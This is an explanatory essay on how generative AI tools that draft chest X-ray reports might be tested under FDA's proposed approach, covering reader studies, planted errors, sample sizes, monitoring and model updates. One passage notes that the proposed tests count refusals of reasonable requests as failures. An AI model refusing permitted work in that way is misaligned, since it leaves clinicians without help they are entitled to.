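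In August 2026, FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asked for comments on how to test and monitor such products. Under the approach it describes, a maker would first test the finished product in bulk without clinicians, which FDA calls benchmarking. Next would come "clinical confirmation", which could range from a test on old cases to a prospective study, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA based the idea on how medicine examines doctors, who are not tested on every situation they might meet.

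The amount of evidence needed would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A drafting tool has fairly little independence, because a radiologist signs the report, but its errors could do great harm, since a missed pneumothorax can kill. FDA has not said how much testing each combination of independence and harm would need (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). FDA's discussion paper is not guidance, and Covington thinks formal guidance could be several steps away.

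### No fixed list of findings

A reader study of a pneumothorax detector needs only one set of positive cases, but the number of cases soon becomes unmanageable for a drafting model because the study needs a set for every finding the model might mention or leave out.

Even if a model misses none of 300 positive cases, the result rules out only miss rates above about 1%, because a model with a 1% miss rate would still miss none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). With one miss, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

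Collecting the positive cases can be even harder. The last row of this table uses the rate of unexpected, urgent pneumothoraxes in Northwestern's test, which was 33 in 97,651 X-rays.

| How common the finding is | Consecutive examinations for 100 positives | For 300 positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| About 1 in 3,000 | 300,000 | 900,000 |

If 12 radiologists each read 20,000 consecutive X-rays with and without drafts, they would write 480,000 reports to test one finding in the 100 patients who have it. A reader study of drafts therefore has to use enriched cases, even though enrichment affects how readers behave.

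Testing many findings separately also produces false successes by chance. A maker that tests 50 findings, each with a 5% risk of a false success, will get 2.5 false successes on average if the drafts improve none of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%. The maker could lower the risk to 0.1% per finding, but would then need about two and a half times as many cases per finding for the same power.

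Requiring every finding to pass would probably reject a model that helps. If the drafts improve readers' performance on all 50 findings and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the chance that all 50 tests succeed is about 1 in 70,000.

A smaller version of this problem already exists for detection software. In its 2022 guidance, FDA says makers who claim a benefit in several subgroups should specify a statistical adjustment in advance. It doesn't expect a study to have enough cases to prove a benefit in subgroups for which the maker claims nothing specific. A drafting study could likewise pool the dangerous findings into one main result and report descriptive figures for each finding.

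The study could then sample the less dangerous findings. An independent group might include every critical finding, one in three of the serious ones and one in ten of the minor ones. It would draw the sample only after the maker has frozen the model, so that the maker can't tune it to the chosen findings. To account for the findings left out, each error on a serious finding would count three times, before any weighting for harm.

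If a model is very bad at one serious finding, the sample of findings has a two-in-three chance of leaving that one out. The model therefore also needs a standalone test on every finding.

### Free text that changes between runs

Detection software produces marks or scores that investigators can compare with the reference standard automatically. With a report, someone has to decide whether a phrase such as "hazy density at the right base" counts as finding a pneumonia. Automated metrics for report text are not reliable enough to be used alone for this decision. According to the Norwegian Directorate of Health, FDA has suggested that numerical methods may be insufficient for generative AI and that qualitative evaluation could help.

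A study can still turn free text into countable results. Investigators define what counts as a match for each sampled finding before the study starts. Reviewers then record whether the signed report describes the finding as present or absent, or doesn't mention it. FDA's 2022 guidance allows scoring by human reviewers and asks makers to explain the reviewers' qualifications, the instructions they receive and how they settle disagreements.

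Some questions that a report addresses have no single correct answer, such as whether a small nodule needs a CT scan. For these, FDA suggests comparing the output with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The choice matters because a draft can be better than the median radiologist's report but worse than the panel's consensus. When a CT scan or follow-up can confirm a critical finding, it is better to compare the draft with what the patient had.

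Scoring thousands of reports by hand is slow, so Innolitics proposes having clinicians score about 1,000 of 10,000 reports, then training a language model on those scores to score the rest. FDA would expect the scoring model to be independent of both the product's maker and the developer of the model that drafts the reports. That seems wise, since a scoring model built on the drafting model could miss the same errors.

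The draft may also change when the model runs again on the same image. Suppose a model omits the pneumothorax from 5% of its drafts for patients who have one. It might omit the finding every time for one patient in 20, or one time in 20 for every patient. A study with one draft per image can't distinguish these cases, which need different remedies. Generating a second draft would often expose the error if the omissions vary between runs, but never if the model always misses the same patients.

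FDA's proposed benchmarks include repeated runs, reworded requests and inputs in a different order. Repeated runs are easy to add, but they can't replace new patients. If the errors in five draft reports on the same image have a correlation of 0.5, then 100 images with five drafts each give as much information as 500 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 167, separate images with one draft each. In the reader study, investigators could store three drafts for each image and assign them to readers at random, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good or bad draft.

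The prompt needs to stay fixed because it is part of the product the radiologist uses. FDA would evaluate the product as the user receives it, not the underlying model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that prompts, safeguards, workflow and the user interface can all affect how the product performs. A developer's results for its model would therefore be weak evidence of how a hospital's drafting tool performs.

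### Open requests and familiar cases

A radiologist using a chat window can ask for things that no study protocol lists, such as a comparison of two X-rays or reassurance that a nodule is benign. FDA's proposed tests would check whether a product stays within its intended scope under misleading prompts and in long conversations. They would also count refusals of reasonable requests as failures.

The simplest solution is to remove the chat window and sell a product that takes an examination and returns a draft report. If the maker keeps the window, readers should be free to use it during the study, and the investigators should record what the readers ask. A hospital that gives its radiologists an ordinary chatbot could still run a reader study, but the result would apply only to the prompt and task tested.

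Investigators can test the model on X-rays taken after its training ended, which avoids public cases that may have been in its training data. FDA's paper also warns about such cases. Investigators also need an agreement that the developer will not train on the test images, because many general-purpose models run on the developer's servers. FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold secret test sets, which would also let models from several makers be tested on the same cases.

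A drawback of new cases is that nobody has followed the patients for long. The Transpara study counted a mammogram as normal only after at least a year of follow-up, and a model could be out of date by then. For chest X-rays, investigators can partly avoid the wait by choosing patients who had a CT scan on the same day, as Lim and colleagues did. But patients who need both tests are sicker than average, so the study would also need some ordinary outpatients.

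### A protocol for chest X-ray drafts

The protocol below is a construction from the designs already described. FDA has not endorsed it, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Product | One model version, prompt and group of settings, frozen before anyone selects the cases |
| Readers | 16 radiologists from several hospitals, with different levels of experience |
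| Cases | 240 with a critical finding, 160 without one, and 40 with a planted error in the draft |
| Findings | All critical ones, and a random sample of the others, with a greater chance of selection for more harmful findings |
| Reference standard | Same-day CT where available, otherwise follow-up or an expert panel |
| Drafts | Three stored versions of each ordinary draft, assigned to readers at random |
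| Control | Ordinary dictation, with the same patient history and earlier images |
| Order | Crossover, with at least four weeks between sessions |
| Scoring | Independent radiologists assess the signed reports without knowing which began as drafts |
| Main result | Share of critical findings missing from the signed report |
| Other results | False critical findings, then time from opening the image to signing |

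In the control arm, radiologists should keep the templates they normally use, because a blank normal template already saves some typing. Ordinary dictation is the wrong comparison at a rural hospital where nobody would read an X-ray until morning, because the alternative to an AI draft there is a delay. FDA asks whether makers should sometimes compare a product with the care a patient would otherwise get, including a late specialist review. A study of such a hospital would have to measure what happened overnight, which a reader study can't do.

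The planted errors would test whether radiologists correct the drafts. Of the 40 drafts with planted errors, 20 would omit a critical finding, ten would invent one, and ten would name the wrong side or describe another patient's X-ray. To make the errors realistic, the investigators would copy ones the model had made on other images. They would tell readers that drafts can be wrong, but not how often, and would put most of the planted errors late in each session, after readers had grown used to working with the drafts.

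Readers would also interpret those 40 images without drafts. Suppose they find 85% of the 20 critical findings on their own, but only 65% when the draft omits them. The difference of 20 percentage points measures how much an incorrect draft harms a radiologist's own reading. The main result has to exclude these cases, because the planted errors would make the drafts look worse than they are.

The catch rate for planted errors can also be combined with the standalone test's error rate to estimate how many errors will reach signed reports. If the model omits 4% of pneumothoraxes in the standalone test and radiologists catch 65% of planted omissions, the drafts' omissions will leave about 1.4% of pneumothoraxes out of signed reports. The true figure is probably higher, because most of the pneumothoraxes that Northwestern's drafts missed were small or uncertain, and a radiologist would find those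 harder to catch than an average planted omission.

Scoring the signed report has the clearest precedent. Aidoc's reviewers rated reports without knowing which ones First Read had helped produce, according to Imaging Technology News. Reviewers may still recognise a model's style, as they did in the study of Janus-Pro-CXR. To limit this, an assistant or a program could first reduce each report to a list of findings, and the reviewers could check the original only where the list is unclear.

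The study should test the results in a fixed order and count time saved only if the drafting tool passes the tests for critical misses and false critical findings. A tool that saves time but causes more critical misses should fail. The test for false critical findings is needed because a tool could reduce misses by mentioning a possible pneumothorax in every report.

### How large the study has to be

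Suppose the product passes if the 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of two percentage points or more in missed critical findings. With *r* readers and *n* critical cases, the variance of the measured change is roughly:

0.0009 ÷ *r* + 0.04 ÷ *n* + 0.16 ÷ (*r* × *n*)

The three numbers are invented. The first covers differences between readers in how the drafts affect them, the second covers differences between cases, and the third covers everything else. With 16 readers and 240 critical cases, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points.

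| True effect of the drafts on critical misses | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3 percentage points fewer | 87% |
| No change | 23% |
| 2 percentage points more | 2.5% |

A product that makes radiologists more accurate can therefore pass a study of ordinary size, but one that only saves time and does no harm would usually fail. To give the second product an 80% chance of passing, its maker would need about 40 readers and 1,550 critical cases. This is a problem for drafting tools, which companies sell largely on speed.

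The two-point limit is also a judgement. A five-point limit would make the study much easier to pass, but would allow 50 more missed findings for every 1,000 patients who have one. FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes, but *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that the agency has skipped the earlier question of how makers of generative products should work out their acceptance criteria.

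The 16 radiologists would write 14,080 reports in total. At two minutes each, they would take about 470 hours, or 29 hours per person. That is a lot for a small company but not for a large radiology practice. Finding the cases and establishing what each patient had could easily take longer.

### Other ways to test a drafting model

FDA's combination of benchmarking and clinical confirmation could be a broad standalone test followed by a reader study on a sample of findings. The standalone test would catch a model that is weak on an unusual finding, and the reader study would show whether radiologists correct its mistakes. According to Wilson Sonsini, FDA notes that the thing to measure may be the "human-AI team", which is the reason to include readers. Harrison.ai would prefer to rely mainly on the standalone test. Neither part would show how radiologists behave after six months with the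 product.

In **silent running**, the model drafts reports for current patients, but nobody involved in their care sees the drafts. The FDA calls this "shadow deployment" and lists it as one form of clinical confirmation. It handles rare findings better than a reader study can, because a hospital group that takes 1,000 chest X-rays a day would collect 20,000 in under three weeks. It also reveals practical failures, such as images that never reach the model.

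Silent running can't detect automation bias, because no radiologist reads the drafts. The radiologist's report is also an imperfect reference standard, so someone would need to review the cases where the draft and the report disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

**Staged release with monitoring** would put the product into use sooner, at first with a few radiologists or for low-risk patients. Innolitics has argued for moving about 90% of the effort from before sale to afterwards, saying that monitoring catches failures nobody could predict. Its clients are makers, who would save money under this plan. FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring. Lenz writes that FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

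Health screening, a possible place to start using drafting tools, might also be where a rare cancer is easiest to miss. Most screening X-rays are normal, and radiologists in Singapore spent a median of only 12 seconds on X-rays that the software called normal. Some support for starting with screening comes from a 2025 statement by the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology, which the blogger jryoungw summarises in *AI 기반 판독문 생성*. For the statement, 20 radiologists evaluated 60 chest X-rays. They reached a positive consensus on drafting tools only for screening, and only on the tools' reliability and on their use in hospitals where a radiologist checks every report.

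Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, Cognita's parent company, described a practical way to monitor drafts in an interview with Hall (2026), *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*. She said that a language model can extract the findings from each final report and compare them with the AI's output. Radiologists then review some of the cases where the two agree and some where they differ, and extrapolate to the rest. Mosaic's data on pre-drafted reports cover eight million examinations, so there are many reports to compare.

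Reviewers must check cases where the draft and the signed report agree, because a radiologist who signs a draft unchanged produces perfect agreement even if the draft is wrong. If radiologists became too trusting, agreement would rise and the product would appear to be improving. Reviewers should therefore read the image before they see either text. They would also need to read many images, because if two in every 1,000 agreeing reports contain a critical miss, they would have to check 500 on average to find one.

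**Local acceptance tests** are short trials at each hospital before it starts using the product. RSNA reports that many practices have found that AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients, and that they must test products rigorously before using them. A local test can show that the model misreads images from one scanner, or that the hospital's system fails to send the model earlier reports. It is not much use for rare findings, because 500 consecutive X-rays would include only two or three examples of a finding present in 1 of 200.

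Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether drafts change what happens to patients. A drafting tool works on every examination, so a large practice could randomly choose which ones get a draft. If radiologists miss a critical finding in two of every 1,000 examinations and drafts halve that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 examinations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to allow for variation between radiologists.

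That number of examinations is less than half the number of women in the MASAI trial. Finding the misses would be the difficult part, because it requires follow-up or a second reading of every image in both groups. A trial that measured only time would be far smaller, but it wouldn't show that the faster reports were safe.

Companies in South Korea have taken drafting software into clinical trials before selling it. Soombit.ai received the country's first approval for such a trial in April 2025, according to *GenAI medical device approved for clinical trial in South Korea* (Yoo, 2025). Deepnoid has completed trials of M4CXR, which drafts chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of abnormality, and the product is now under regulatory review, according to Asia Business Daily. A company can evidently complete a trial of a broad drafting product, at least if it keeps the version fixed.

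### Models replaced every few months

Innolitics objects that a study before sale measures only a "snapshot" of one model version on one group of patients. This objection is serious for general-purpose models. GPT-5's lead on the first RadLE test lasted about two months. A crossover study needs at least four weeks between its two sessions, and investigators must also collect cases, establish the reference standard, and score the reports. By the time they finish, the developer may have released a better model, and patients could be worse off if hospitals had to keep using the old one.

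A maker could respond by releasing fewer versions. It does not have to adopt every new model, and a version that has passed a study may be preferable to a newer one with a higher benchmark score but unknown effects on readers. RSNA wants practices to have long-term access to earlier versions, partly so that they can investigate problems after an update. That access depends on the developer, which might stop running an old model because few other customers want it.

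The maker could also keep a panel of radiologists and a growing bank of private cases, then run a smaller study for each major update. Sixteen readers could report 100 X-rays with the new drafts in less than four hours each. If 60 of the X-rays had critical findings, and the investigators compared the results with ordinary dictation on the same images, the formula above gives a standard error of about three percentage points. The study could reliably detect only an increase of about eight points in critical misses, which is enough to catch an update that seriously misled radiologists but not one that made them slightly careless.

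Some of the first study's results might carry over to later versions of the model. Radiologists who overlook omissions in one model's drafts will probably overlook them in another's. The exact catch rate is less likely to hold, because a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to see. The maker could use the standalone test to compare the types of error in the old and new drafts, and repeat the full reader study only if the types had changed a lot.

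Frequent updates also make monitoring harder. A hospital that reports 200 chest X-rays a day and uses each model version for 90 days will report 18,000 examinations with each version. If two signed reports in 1,000 miss a critical finding, 36 of those reports will miss one. Clinicians who review 1% of the reports will check 180 and find 0.36 misses on average, so there is about a 70% chance that they find none before the next version arrives. Pooling data from 100 hospitals would help a great deal, but only if they all used the same version and prompt.

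When models are replaced often, the evidence from both monitoring and reader studies becomes weaker. A reader study can still reveal a large problem in a few days of reading because it includes a high proportion of dangerous cases. Monitoring is better for finding problems that develop slowly, but only if the product stays the same for long enough.

RSNA wants FDA to make change control plans compulsory, but the public record of existing plans is not very reassuring. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology AI devices with a plan, cleared up to April 2026. Their public summaries didn't mention continuous performance monitoring or how far performance could drift before the maker had to retrain the model. The makers may have given FDA these details privately, but hospitals can't see them.

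The developer of a general-purpose model may also change it without telling the company that sells the drafting tool. FDA has asked how such companies should detect these changes. Innolitics suggests running a fixed test every night and comparing the results with earlier ones, which should reveal a large change within a day. A contract that requires notice of updates would help too. The company could switch the drafts off and let radiologists dictate as usual until it had checked the new version.
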